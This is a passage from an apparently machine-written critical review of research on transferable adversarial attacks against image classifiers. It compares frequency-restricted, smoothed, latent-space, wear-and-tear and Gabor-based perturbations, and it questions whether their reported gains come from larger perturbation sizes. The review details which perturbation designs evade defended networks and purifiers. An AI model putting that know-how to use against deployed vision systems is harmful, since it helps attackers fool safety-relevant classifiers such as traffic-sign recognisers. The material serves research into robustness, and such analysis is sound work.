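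In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023) used the surrogate's loss to choose which frequency coefficients of the perturbation to keep. After each step of the attack, they separated δ into brightness and two colour channels, applied the DCT and deleted some of the coefficients with a mask. They then adjusted the mask to maximise the surrogate's loss on the masked image.

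They also tried fixed and random masks. These are the average success rates on six standard targets, with a ResNet-50 as surrogate. MI-FGSM is another name for MIM, and SI-NI-FGSM is a variant that also uses dimmed copies of the image.

| Mask | MI-FGSM | SI-NI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Random, fixed | 31.4% | 34.5% |
| Random, redrawn at each step | 31.7% | 28.5% |
| Lowest frequencies, fixed | 40.0% | 40.3% |
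| Learned | 41.0% | 42.4% |

The fixed low-frequency mask achieved most of the gain, so learning the mask added little. When Wu and colleagues kept only the highest frequencies, most success rates fell to zero.

This result may come as much from removing colour as from removing fine grain, which makes it weaker evidence that low frequencies transfer better. By default, the learned mask keeps 90% of the brightness coefficients and only 5% of those in each colour channel, so most of what it deletes is colour. The team also found that transfer improved as they gave brightness a larger share of the coefficients they kept.

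The paper's description of the mask also has a problem. It says the attack transforms the whole image, then cuts the grid of coefficients into 8×8 tiles and applies the same mask to each. In that order, every mask entry would affect coefficients from all over the spectrum, and a "low" mask would not be a low-pass filter. The paper's ordering of the entries from low to high makes sense only if the attack cuts the image into blocks before transforming them, as JPEG does.

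### Standard and defended targets

Sharma and colleagues' main finding is that the advantage of low frequencies depends on the target. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, using one or three surrogates at a time, either standard or adversarially trained. The targets were a standard network, an adversarially trained network, and four copies of the latter, each protected by one of the top four preprocessors from a 2017 competition: a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shifts and rotations, and a median filter.

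Low-frequency perturbations transferred to the defended targets much better than unrestricted ones, and the preprocessors gave the adversarially trained network almost no extra protection against the low-frequency ones. But restricting the frequencies did not improve transfer between standard networks. It also did not make targeted attacks transfer to defended networks, even with a budget of 32/255.

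The low-frequency perturbations were about as effective against defended targets as against the standard one, whereas the unrestricted perturbations were much more effective against the standard one. The example above gives the same pattern if the standard target agrees fairly well with the surrogate on fine grain and the defended target hardly responds to it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. They left open whether low frequencies are inherently hard to defend or whether adversarial training had rarely included them.

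An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the second explanation. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) builds on DeepFool, which finds a nearby point on the model's decision boundary. SmoothFool takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that point, blurs it with a Gaussian filter of standard deviation σ pixels, and moves the image along the blurred direction. It repeats these steps until the model's answer changes.

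They then tested the perturbations on ResNet-18 networks with various defences. IGSM in the table is PGD without a random starting point, and the numbers are the percentages of images that fooled each network:

| Defence | IGSM | SmoothFool, σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on FGSM | 32.6 | 58.6 | 70.7 | 78.0 |
| Training on PGD | 21.0 | 57.2 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Training on SmoothFool, σ = 1 | 22.8 | 11.5 | 42.9 | 53.4 |

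Dabouei and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew nothing about the defence, so each column should contain the same perturbations. Training on slightly smooth perturbations reduced their success rate from over 57% to 11.5%, and also helped against smoother ones, though much less. It is therefore possible to defend against low-frequency perturbations, at least in this range.

Comparisons across a row are less informative. SmoothFool keeps going until it crosses the boundary, and the path is usually longer in a blurred direction. If blurring keeps a share s of the direction's energy and deletes the rest, the path to a flat boundary is 1/√s times as long. With σ = 2, the average ℓ2 norm on an undefended ResNet-18 was 1.60, compared with 0.21 for DeepFool. Smoother perturbations may have beaten the defences partly because they were larger.

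Sharma and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10. They attacked an adversarially trained network with a fixed budget of 8/255 and kept fewer and fewer of the lowest frequencies:

| Coefficients kept | Attack on the network itself | From an adversarially trained surrogate | From a standard surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24×24 | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
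| 16×16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8×8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4×4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Given the network's 12.9% error rate on clean images, perturbations from the standard surrogate hardly transferred, so that column can't show an effect of frequency. With the adversarially trained surrogate, every reduction made transfer worse. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the small images, which lack a rich spectrum. But the training methods also differed. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD perturbations, while the ImageNet network came from ensemble adversarial training, which uses perturbations made on other models. Either difference could explain why the low-frequency advantage disappeared.

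Guesmi and Shafique provide more recent evidence that the target model matters. Their attack, TESSER, blurs the input and also rescales the gradients for different image patches inside the surrogate transformer. The abstract reports a success rate on transformers 7.2 points higher than ATT's, but TESSER's averages include the surrogate and ATT's do not. Without the surrogate, the averages are 85.0% for TESSER and 80.4% for ATT, a gain of 4.6 points. The gain was 6.8 points on standard CNNs and 9.7 on adversarially trained ones.

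We would expect this order if smoothness helped most against defended targets. But gradient scaling may explain the pattern, and the main ablation varies only where in the transformer the attack scales the gradients. The blur is also slight, since stripes two pixels wide keep 79% of their amplitude.

Wu and colleagues found no such difference between targets. Their method improved transfer by an average of 11.7% against standard targets and 10.5% against adversarially trained ones, across three surrogates and five base attacks.

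### Equal budgets, unequal sizes

For standard targets, Sharma et al. found no improvement in transfer from low frequencies, but Dabouei et al. and Wu et al. found one. Differences in perturbation size may explain the conflict.

The unrestricted version of Sharma and colleagues' one-step attack is FGSM, so its RMSE is close to 16. The low-frequency version takes the same sign step, but the mask then removes some of the perturbation's energy. If the gradients behave like Gaussian noise, at least 64% of the energy remains, so the RMSE is about 13 or more. Low-frequency perturbations therefore work better than larger unrestricted ones against defended targets, and this is the strongest evidence that frequency itself matters. Against standard targets, the smaller size might have offset a real benefit of low frequencies.

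Dabouei and colleagues rescaled every perturbation to give it a largest change of 16 levels, then measured transfer between standard ImageNet networks:

| Blur | VGG-16 to ResNet-101 | VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | ResNet-101 to VGG-16 | ResNet-101 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 15.0% |
| σ = 5 | 15.8% | 13.6% | 17.0% | 18.8% |
| σ = 10 | 20.7% | 15.3% | 19.9% | 22.5% |

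Transfer rose in every column, and also with two other kinds of blur. But perturbations with the same peak can have different RMSEs. In Gaussian white noise on a 224×224 colour image, the largest of the 150,528 entries in magnitude is about 4.6 times the RMSE, so a peak of 16 levels corresponds to an RMSE of about 3.5. After a blur with σ = 10, the largest entry is a smaller multiple of the RMSE, and the same peak corresponds to an RMSE of about 4.6. DeepFool's perturbations are not Gaussian noise, and if a few of their pixels stand out more sharply, blurring at a fixed peak would increase the RMSE further. Some of the improvement in transfer could therefore come from the larger RMSE.

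The difference in size could be much greater for Wu and colleagues, who divide the ordinary ℓ∞ budget by the fraction of coefficients that the mask keeps. They say this makes the comparison fair. If the mask keeps a third of the coefficients, their attack gets a budget of 24/255 when the baseline gets 8/255. Deleting two-thirds of the coefficients of white noise reduces its RMSE only by a factor of √3, so tripling the budget more than makes up for the loss.

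With MI-FGSM, the random masks transferred no better than the unmasked attack. If they kept the same fraction of coefficients as the low mask, they had the same larger budget, so the larger budget was not enough by itself to improve transfer. But it could have increased the benefit of keeping low frequencies, and the experiment does not show how well the low mask would transfer at the baseline's budget.

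### Searching in a compressed image

Shaar and colleagues report much larger gains with Latent Transfer Attack (LTA), which restricts the search indirectly. LTA uses the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. LTA changes the code over 150 steps to raise the surrogate's loss on the decoded image. Each position in the grid corresponds to 8×8 pixels, so small changes to the code tend to produce smooth changes in the image.

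At every step, LTA averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image. Every ten steps, it also smooths the accumulated change to the latent code.

With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, LTA's average success rate was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best baseline, P2FA. Both averages include the surrogate itself. Leaving it out gives 88.7% for LTA, 82.2% for BFA and 81.3% for P2FA. (P2FA and BFA are attacks that try to disrupt a network's internal features.) The averages for different kinds of target show where the gain comes from:

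| Attack | Four other CNNs | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 70.8% |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 47.9% |
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 44.0% |

P2FA beat LTA on all four of the other CNNs. LTA led on transformers, and by a wider margin against the defences, which included adversarial training, denoisers and DiffPure. Shaar and colleagues attribute the gains to low-frequency structure that CNNs and transformers share and that is hard for purifiers to remove.

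But LTA's perturbations are also larger than the stated budget allows. The evidence is in the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the RMSE on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}}\ \text{dB}.$$

If no entry changes by more than 16 levels, the RMSE is at most 16 and the PSNR is at least 24.05 dB. LTA's average PSNR is 22.26 dB, so at least some of its images must exceed the 16-level limit. That average corresponds to an RMSE of about 19.7, compared with about 12 for the momentum attacks that Chen and colleagues measured.

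LTA can exceed the budget because it penalises changes beyond it instead of clipping them. The penalty is ten times the average excess, with pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1, so an average excess of 10 levels gives a penalty of 10 × 10/255, or about 0.39. The classification loss can rise by several units once the surrogate is confidently wrong, so exceeding the budget often raises the loss by more than the penalty.

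Part of the change comes from encoding and decoding the image, which without any attack already gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or an RMSE of about 12.8, and an average success rate of only 10.2%. The comparison is still not at equal strength. LTA may have an advantage on transformers at a matched RMSE, but these results do not establish how large it would be.

### How smooth is too smooth?

The ablation of LTA seems to show that further smoothing hurts transfer:

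| Version | Average success | PSNR | RMSE, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the latent code only | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 25.9 |
| The same with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 18.1 |
| Full LTA without smoothing | 98.2% | 19.76 dB | 26.2 |
| Full LTA | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 19.7 |

Smoothing reduced the success rate of the basic search by 14.8 points, but it also halved the energy of the perturbation. Either change could account for the drop, and Shaar and colleagues did not compare versions that differed in smoothness but had the same RMSE. In the ablation, the most transferable version of LTA was not the smoothest. With smoothing on, adding the random resizing and cropping raised the success rate from 82.0% to 90.3%, but it also made the perturbation slightly larger.

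Dabouei and colleagues found a limit to smoothness when they computed universal perturbations on a VGG-16:

| Blur | VGG-16 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 54.6% |
| σ = 1 | 79.6% | 66.0% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| σ = 5 | 82.2% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| σ = 10 | 84.5% | 68.7% | 69.1% | 55.9% | 61.6% |

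Between σ = 5 and σ = 10, transfer to three networks fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points but stayed higher than without blur. The team attributes the drop to the cap on perturbation size, which at some point becomes too tight because smoother perturbations need to be larger to work. Transfer to Inception-v3 was still rising at σ = 10, so the best amount of smoothing depends on the target. The perturbations for individual images showed no such decline over the range tested.

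In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) changed the models instead of the perturbations. They trained some networks on low-pass filtered images and others on high-pass filtered images. Each of these networks kept its filter at the input, so it could classify unfiltered images. They then measured transfer between these networks and ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, the house-number dataset SVHN, and a ten-class selection from ImageNet.

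Perturbations transferred worse in both directions as the low-pass filter became stricter. Transfer from the ordinary network to a low-pass network is close to a test of filtering δ after computing it, because the target's filter removes part of δ, and so shrinks it, before it reaches the network. In the other direction, perturbations computed on a low-pass network were mostly low-frequency. Their weaker transfer fits the CIFAR-10 results of Sharma and colleagues, who also saw transfer decline when they narrowed the band without retraining the surrogate.

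Perturbations from the ordinary network transferred about equally well to all the high-pass networks, reducing their accuracy to roughly 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on the ImageNet selection. But perturbations from the high-pass networks transferred less well to the ordinary network the stricter the filter was. Bernhard and colleagues concluded that effective perturbations must exploit a wide part of the spectrum and can't rely on high frequencies alone.

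The results support the claim about high frequencies better than the claim about a wide spectrum. A network trained only on blurred images learns to classify differently, and its perturbations may transfer badly because of that rather than because their spectrum is narrow. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the low-frequency perturbations that fooled defended ImageNet networks came from surrogates trained on ordinary images.

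FRA-Attack (2026) is described in terms of frequency but doesn't belong in this comparison, because it applies its DCT to patch embeddings, the lists of numbers that a transformer computes from patches of the image. "High frequency" there refers to rapid variation within the embeddings, not in brightness across the pixels, so high frequencies of this kind could help the attack even if δ is smooth.

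### Conditions for a low-frequency advantage

The size of the perturbations and the type of target both affect how far each result can be generalised:

| Source | Method | Where it helped | Where it did not | Size of the perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Restricted search | Defended ImageNet networks | Standard ImageNet targets; CIFAR-10; targeted transfer | One-step low-frequency perturbations were smaller |
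| Dabouei and colleagues | Search along blurred directions | Standard ImageNet CNNs | Universal perturbations beyond σ = 5, on three of five networks | Same peak for individual images, but probably a larger RMSE |
| Bernhard and colleagues | Networks trained on filtered images | Nowhere: stricter low-pass filters reduced transfer | All three datasets | Same ℓ∞ budget, but filtered targets saw less of δ |
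| Wu and colleagues | Restricted search that mostly removes colour | Standard and adversarially trained targets | Little gain from learning the mask | Three times the baseline's ℓ∞ budget, as written |
| Guesmi and Shafique | Blurred input plus gradient scaling | All groups of targets, most on defended CNNs | No separate result for the blur | Same ℓ∞ budget; RMSE not compared |
| Shaar and colleagues | Search in a latent code | Transformers and defences | Other CNNs, with a ResNet-50 surrogate | Average RMSE above the stated limit |

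The case for low-frequency perturbations is strongest for untargeted attacks on large photographs when the target's defence works mainly against fine grain. For standard targets, the studies that report a benefit either allowed the low-frequency perturbations to be larger or also changed something else. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to compute low-frequency and unrestricted perturbations on the same surrogate, scale both to the same RMSE within the same ℓ∞ limit, and compare their transfer rates for each type of target.

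## Do perturbations spread over more of the image or spectrum transfer better?

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* argues that perturbations transfer better when their energy is spread over the spectrum and their changes are scattered over the image. This is almost the opposite of an explanation that favors low-frequency perturbations, which leave most of the spectrum empty.

A perturbation cannot be confined to both a few pixels and a few frequencies. For any non-zero perturbation of one colour channel, the number of changed pixels times the number of non-zero Fourier coefficients is at least the number of pixels. In the 4×4 examples, this product is 1 × 16 for the single changed pixel and 16 × 1 for the checkerboard, so both have the minimum of 16. A perturbation can be spread over both the image and the spectrum, as random noise is.

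### Simulated damage to traffic signs

The wear-and-tear attack, AdvWT, alters a sign using a generator network trained on about 4,500 photographs of damaged and undamaged signs. The generator takes a clean photograph and a "style code", a list of numbers that controls how the damage looks, and redraws the sign with cracks, rust, fading or dirt. The attack varies the code at random to find one that makes the classifier err. It uses the surrogate's confidence scores but not its gradients, and it sets no limit on the perturbation's norm.

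The team compared AdvWT with attacks that imitate laser beams, shadows and reflected light. They used eight classifiers (five CNNs and three transformers), and each served in turn as the surrogate for the other seven. They tested on two sets of traffic signs, GTSRB-HQ with 309 images and Hybrid with 604. The last two columns below show transfer rates averaged over the eight surrogates.

| Attack | Spectral entropy | Largest-region ratio | Coverage | Elongation | Transfer, GTSRB-HQ | Transfer, Hybrid |
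|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 4.5 | 0.68 | 26.6% | 2.43 | 21% | 30% |
| Shadow | 10.4 | 0.52 | 27.0% | 1.85 | 22% | 33% |
| Reflected light | 14.2 | 0.46 | 49.3% | 2.05 | 25% | 38% |
| Wear and tear | 16.5 | 0.28 | 35.1% | 1.79 | 32% | 49% |

On both datasets, the attacks that transfer better have higher entropy and a lower largest-region ratio. Coverage does not follow this order, because reflected light changes more of the sign than AdvWT does, and neither does elongation, because reflected light makes longer shapes than shadows do. So if spread matters here, what matters is how finely the attack breaks up the changed area, not how large that area is.

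But four attacks are a small sample. A measure unrelated to transfer would rank them correctly by chance one time in 24. With four such measures, the chance that at least one ranks them correctly is about 16% if the measures are independent. Two did so here, but those two probably overlap, since many small marks running in all directions would both raise the entropy and lower the largest-region ratio.

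The order is also less stable than the averages suggest. The four attacks follow the table's order in only 9 of the 16 combinations of surrogate and dataset. AdvWT comes first in 15 of the 16, so the results mostly show that AdvWT transfers better than the other three, not that transfer rises steadily with entropy. On GTSRB-HQ, the shadow leads the laser by one point, and that lead depends on correcting what is probably a misprint. The transfer table gives 79.06% for laser perturbations going from a ResNet-18 to MaxViT, a transformer, but the average printed in the same row requires 9.06%. If 79.06% were right, the laser would be ahead.

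### Stronger attacks, different counts

How often each attack fooled its own surrogate could explain the order equally well, and more simply, because an attack that often fails on the model it was searching against has fewer working perturbations to transfer. On GTSRB-HQ, the laser fooled its surrogate on 60% of images, the shadow on 73%, reflected light on 85% and AdvWT on 93%. On Hybrid the figures were 70%, 81%, 87% and 91%.

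The attacks also had no common size limit. The team set AdvWT's maximum strength to fool the classifier on about 98% of test images. Coverage alone can make a perturbation much larger. If two attacks change each affected pixel by the same amount, the one covering 49% of the image has an RMSE 36% larger than the one covering 27%.

The team also seems not to have calculated transfer rates the same way for every attack. With MobileNet as surrogate on GTSRB-HQ, the laser's transfer rates correspond to whole numbers of images out of 309 (33.01% is 102 images). AdvWT's rates do not fit a total of 309, but they do fit 293, the number of images on which AdvWT had fooled MobileNet. The totals match in the same way for three other surrogates. AdvWT's transfer rates therefore seem to leave out the images on which it had failed to fool the surrogate, while the laser's rates include its failures.

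This could change the ranking. If every laser image that fooled a target had also fooled its surrogate, the laser's transfer rate, counted AdvWT's way, would average 38%, above AdvWT's 32%. That is an upper limit, because some of those images probably fooled only the target. On Hybrid, the laser's rates mix the two methods, with some surrogates counted over all 604 images and others only over the successes. A fair test would use the same images for every attack and compare the attacks at equal RMSE or equal success on the surrogate.

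### An entropy that does not fit its bins

An entropy of 16.5 bits requires more than 92,000 bins, which is far too many for orientation. One colour channel of these 256-pixel-wide images has only 65,536 coefficients, so even giving each coefficient its own bin would allow at most 16 bits.

Other units make it worse. With natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones, a value of 16.5 would need 14.6 million bins.

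Two other calculations could produce the number, though neither fits the description. One treats all the coefficients of all three channels as a single distribution, which allows up to 17.6 bits. White noise would score about 17.0 bits, so AdvWT's perturbations would have to be nearly as flat, which seems implausible for fading and patches of dirt. The other adds up the entropies of the three channels. Each channel would then need only 5.5 bits, which is possible with 46 orientation bins.

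The ranking may be right even if the scale is wrong. Most of a straight edge's energy is in waves that run at right angles to it, so the energy of a laser beam, which has two long parallel edges, is concentrated in few directions. The energy of a shadow with a simple outline is spread over a few more, and that of cracks and stains over all directions. Orientation entropy would then be a rough count of edge directions, which is a reasonable thing to measure on a damaged sign.

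### What the cited papers support

The team connects entropy with transfer by citing two earlier Fourier studies, which it says suggest that spread-out spectra reflect weaknesses shared by many models. One of them, by Yin and colleagues, used no surrogates, so it provides no evidence about whether perturbations with broader spectra transfer better.

The other is by Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*. They concluded that universal perturbations are "a strictly high-frequency phenomenon". "Universal" here means that one perturbation works on many images, not on many models, and their main experiments did not test whether a perturbation made for one network works on another. The conclusion is in dispute, since Dabouei and colleagues found that blurring universal perturbations made them work better, both on the surrogate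 and on other networks.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the entropy measure, but for a different purpose. They computed it over every element of an image's Fourier transform and took a higher value to mean more high-frequency content. This is sensible for photographs, whose energy starts out concentrated at low frequencies and can only spread to higher ones, but it fails for perturbations, as the checkerboard showed.

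They used the measure mainly on clean photographs, to study which classes resist a universal attack. They ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes by entropy and by attack success, and took the cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings as a sign that frequency matters. But two random rankings of 1,000 classes have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 unless one subtracts the average rank first, so 0.68 is evidence of a link only if they did that. Either way, the result concerns the spectrum of the image under attack, not of the perturbation.

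### Can spread and low frequencies both help?

A perturbation can be both low-frequency and widely spread, because entropy does not depend on which frequencies hold the energy. The low-frequency mask of Sharma and colleagues kept 128×128 of the 299×299 coefficients. A perturbation that used all of those evenly would have an entropy of 14 bits, compared with a maximum of 16.4 for the whole spectrum. With orientation bins, low frequency and maximum entropy do not conflict at all, since low-frequency waves running in every direction already reach the maximum.

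The earlier experiments do count against the stronger claim that spread by itself produces transfer. Sharma and colleagues' random masks let perturbations spread over the whole spectrum, with the same maximum entropy as the low-frequency masks, yet the low-frequency perturbations did better. Tsuzuku and Sato's single wave has its energy at one frequency, which gives it almost the lowest entropy possible. It still harmed all four of their networks far more than random noise, which occupies every frequency, although they had chosen the wave for that effect.

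AdvWT's results are weaker evidence about frequency than those of either experiment, because the team did not separate low from high frequencies. Fading and dirt are broad changes, while cracks and flaking paint have fine edges. Any of these could cause the transfer. To find out, one could filter the finished perturbations into low and high frequency bands, rescale the parts to the same RMSE and test each on the target models.

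### Keeping the changes on the object

Other researchers argue that a perturbation should be concentrated on the object in the picture. Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, studied generators that learn to produce a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Such a generator builds up the perturbation in a series of blocks. The team suspected that later blocks lose information about the object and spread the changes over the background, where they depend more on the particular surrogate.

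To check this, they took the activations (the intermediate values) in each of six blocks and clustered them into foreground and background. They compared the foreground cluster with the object's true outline using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The table below gives the results for six earlier attacks. "Variability" is the standard deviation of the IoU across the blocks, and the last column shows it after they added their own training method.

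| Attack | IoU, early blocks | Middle | Late | Variability | With the new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 37.7% | 36.7% | 32.1% | 2.77 | 1.51 |
| LTP | 32.5% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 2.59 | 2.98 |
| BIA | 36.2% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 2.82 | 2.06 |
| GAMA | 36.6% | 36.0% | 31.6% | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| FACL | 36.5% | 34.4% | 31.8% | 2.19 | 1.17 |
| PDCL | 35.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% | 2.08 | 0.71 |

Overlap with the object falls from the early blocks to the late ones in all six attacks. Jeong and colleagues report that attacks with lower variability transfer better, which is a claim about consistency, not about how much of the perturbation lies on the object. PDCL has the lowest variability of the six, but it overlaps the object less than CDA does at every stage.

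Their training method keeps a second copy of the generator, whose weights are a running average of the first one's, and penalises the first generator when its early activations drift too far from the copy's. They report that adding this to existing attacks consistently improves transfer. But variability rose for LTP, so if LTP's transfer also improved, a fall in variability cannot explain that improvement.

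The IoU values are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the object fills 30% of a picture, a mask covering the entire picture has an IoU of 30%, about the same as the late blocks. Strong activations don't guarantee a strong perturbation in the same place, because a generator can respond strongly to an object's outline and then leave it unchanged. Measuring precision and recall on the finished δ, as Pochimireddy and colleagues did for other attacks, would test the idea more directly, provided the compared perturbations had the same RMSE.

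### Changing whole regions, or only a few pixels

An older proposal ties the perturbation to the image in another way. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Matters*, group the pixels of an image by colour channel and brightness, and change all the pixels in a group by the same amount. In symbols,

$$\delta=\sum_{s,v}\eta_{s,v}\,b_{s,v},$$

where $b_{s,v}$ is a mask equal to 1 on the pixels of channel s in brightness range v and 0 elsewhere, and $\eta_{s,v}$ is the change they all receive. With three channels and two brightness ranges, six numbers determine the whole perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries that an ordinary attack can set separately.

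The grouping in their experiments does not depend on position, so two dark pixels on opposite sides of the image change together. The attack in effect adjusts the image's tones, for instance by darkening bright areas and lightening dark ones. Such a perturbation can cover the whole image, and it has edges only where a channel's brightness crosses from one range to another.

Peng and colleagues report that these perturbations lose little of their success on other models of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, even with defences in place. They argue that a change following the image's own structure still looks natural when it is large, so the attacker can use a larger budget, and that this budget, rather than the layout itself, improves transfer. This agrees with the evidence on size from Chen and colleagues, but it means the comparison cannot separate the effect of structure from that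 of size. Even with equal ℓ∞ budgets, the sizes could differ. If all six numbers reach the limit, the RMSE equals the limit, whereas PGD's RMSE stays well below it.

Sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels, are the opposite extreme, and for them the effect of size is severe. If a perturbation changes a fraction f of the entries by c levels each, its RMSE is c√f. To reach an RMSE of 12, about that of the momentum attacks that transferred well for Chen and colleagues, it needs these changes:

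| Entries changed | Change needed at each |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12 levels |
| 50% | 17 levels |
| 10% | 38 levels |
| 1% | 120 levels |

Under the usual limit of 16 levels, then, a sparse perturbation is always small, so if it transferred poorly, the cause could be its size rather than its sparsity. Duhme and colleagues and Shirian and colleagues both ran experiments on sparsity, but they measured success only on the attacked model, so their results don't show how sparsity affects transfer. The results with capped ℓ1 attacks make it plausible that an attacker could spread out a sparse perturbation without weakening it on the surrogate, but they don't show whether the spread-out version would transfer better.

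### Space and frequency together

A pixel has an exact position but no particular frequency, while a Fourier wave has an exact frequency but no position. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, use Gabor functions, which lie between the two. Each is a short burst of waves that fades out away from its centre, so it has an approximate position, frequency and direction. A Gabor frame is a set of overlapping Gabor functions with more members than the image has pixels, so the same image can be written as a sum of them in many ways.

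Instead of capping each pixel, Kouni and colleagues limit a weighted sum of the squared Gabor coefficients. The weights reduce the influence of functions that overlap strongly with others, so that redundant ones do not dominate. In terms of pixels, the limit has the form

$$\delta^{\top}M\,\delta\le\varepsilon_G^2,$$

where the matrix M contains the Gabor functions and their weights. The allowed perturbations fill an ellipsoid, which is a sphere stretched by different amounts in different directions. At every step, the attack multiplies the gradient by the inverse of M, which favours the directions in which the ellipsoid is long.

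They compared their attack with AutoAttack, which works on pixels, and with F-PGD, a version of PGD that works with Fourier coefficients. The average transfer rates between different models were:

| Attack | ImageNet, standard models | ImageNet, defended | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor-based | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
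| F-PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |

Kouni and colleagues attribute these very large differences to the way the Gabor constraint spreads energy over directions that many models are sensitive to. But the attacks' budgets are not comparable in the usual sense. AutoAttack and F-PGD had an ℓ∞ limit ε of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. For the Gabor attack, the team set the limit so that the ellipsoid had the same volume as the ℓ∞ region.

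Equal volume does not imply equal size. An ellipse that reaches 10 units in one direction and 0.1 in the other has the same area as a circle of radius 1, and an attacker free to move anywhere inside it can go ten times as far. In an image, the team's formula allows a perturbation along one axis of the ellipsoid to reach an RMSE of about

$$0.48\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{G/\lambda},$$

where λ is the eigenvalue of M for that axis (small for a long axis) and G is the geometric mean of all the eigenvalues. If the ellipsoid were a perfect sphere, the RMSE would be at most 0.48ε, less than half of what the ℓ∞ limit permits. Along an axis whose eigenvalue is a hundredth of the mean, it would be 4.8ε. The ℓ∞ limit never permits more than ε. How much of the gain comes from size therefore depends on how stretched the ellipsoid is, and on how far the attack uses its long axes.

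The team also shows examples in which its adversarial images have a higher SSIM than those of the other attacks. SSIM is a poor substitute for RMSE here, because it changes little when brightness shifts over a broad area. Raising a patch's mean brightness from 120 to 140 levels without changing its texture lowers the score by only about 0.01.

The choice of comparison attacks may also widen the gap. AutoAttack was designed to test the robustness of the model it attacks, not to transfer to other models. The momentum attacks common in transfer research would be a harder test.

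Comparing AutoAttack with F-PGD is fairer because both had the same ℓ∞ limit. On ImageNet, they transferred about equally well to both standard and defended models. On CIFAR-100, F-PGD was 16 points worse against standard models and less than 2 points better against defended ones. Under the same limit, working with frequencies instead of pixels gave no general advantage.

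## Does it matter for transfer whether the parts of a perturbation depend on one another?

Two changed regions of an image can do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone, or less if, for example, either one is enough to hide the same feature. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is their interaction. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) argue that perturbations whose parts interact strongly transfer poorly, because the parts combine in a way that works only against the surrogate.

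Coverage, smoothness and the other layout measures can be computed from δ alone. Computing interaction also requires a model, so a perturbation has a separate interaction score for each model it is tested on.

### The Shapley value and the interaction index

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n regions of the perturbation, Ω is the set of all of them, and v(S) is the damage to the model when only the regions in S are perturbed. If one adds the regions in a random order, the Shapley value of region i is the average increase in damage at the moment when i joins:

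$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The values of all the regions add up to the total damage, v(Ω) − v(∅). The Shapley interaction index for regions i and j averages their joint effect minus their separate effects over all combinations of the other regions:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

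With only two regions, the sum has a single term. Suppose a perturbation changes the left and right halves of an image, and two models have these losses:

| Perturbed | Loss on model 1 | Loss on model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Left half | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Right half | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Both halves | 2.0 | 1.3 |

On model 1, the left half of the perturbation alone raises the loss by 0.3, the right half by 0.5, and both together by 1.8. The interaction is 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.0. The left half adds 0.3 if it comes first and 1.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.8, and the right half's is 1.0. On model 2, the same perturbation has an interaction of 1.1 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.2. The interaction accounts for more than half of the perturbation's effect on model 1, but on model 2 the two halves together raise the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects.

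Wang and colleagues measure damage by the margin rather than the loss. The margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class.

### Measuring it on a photograph

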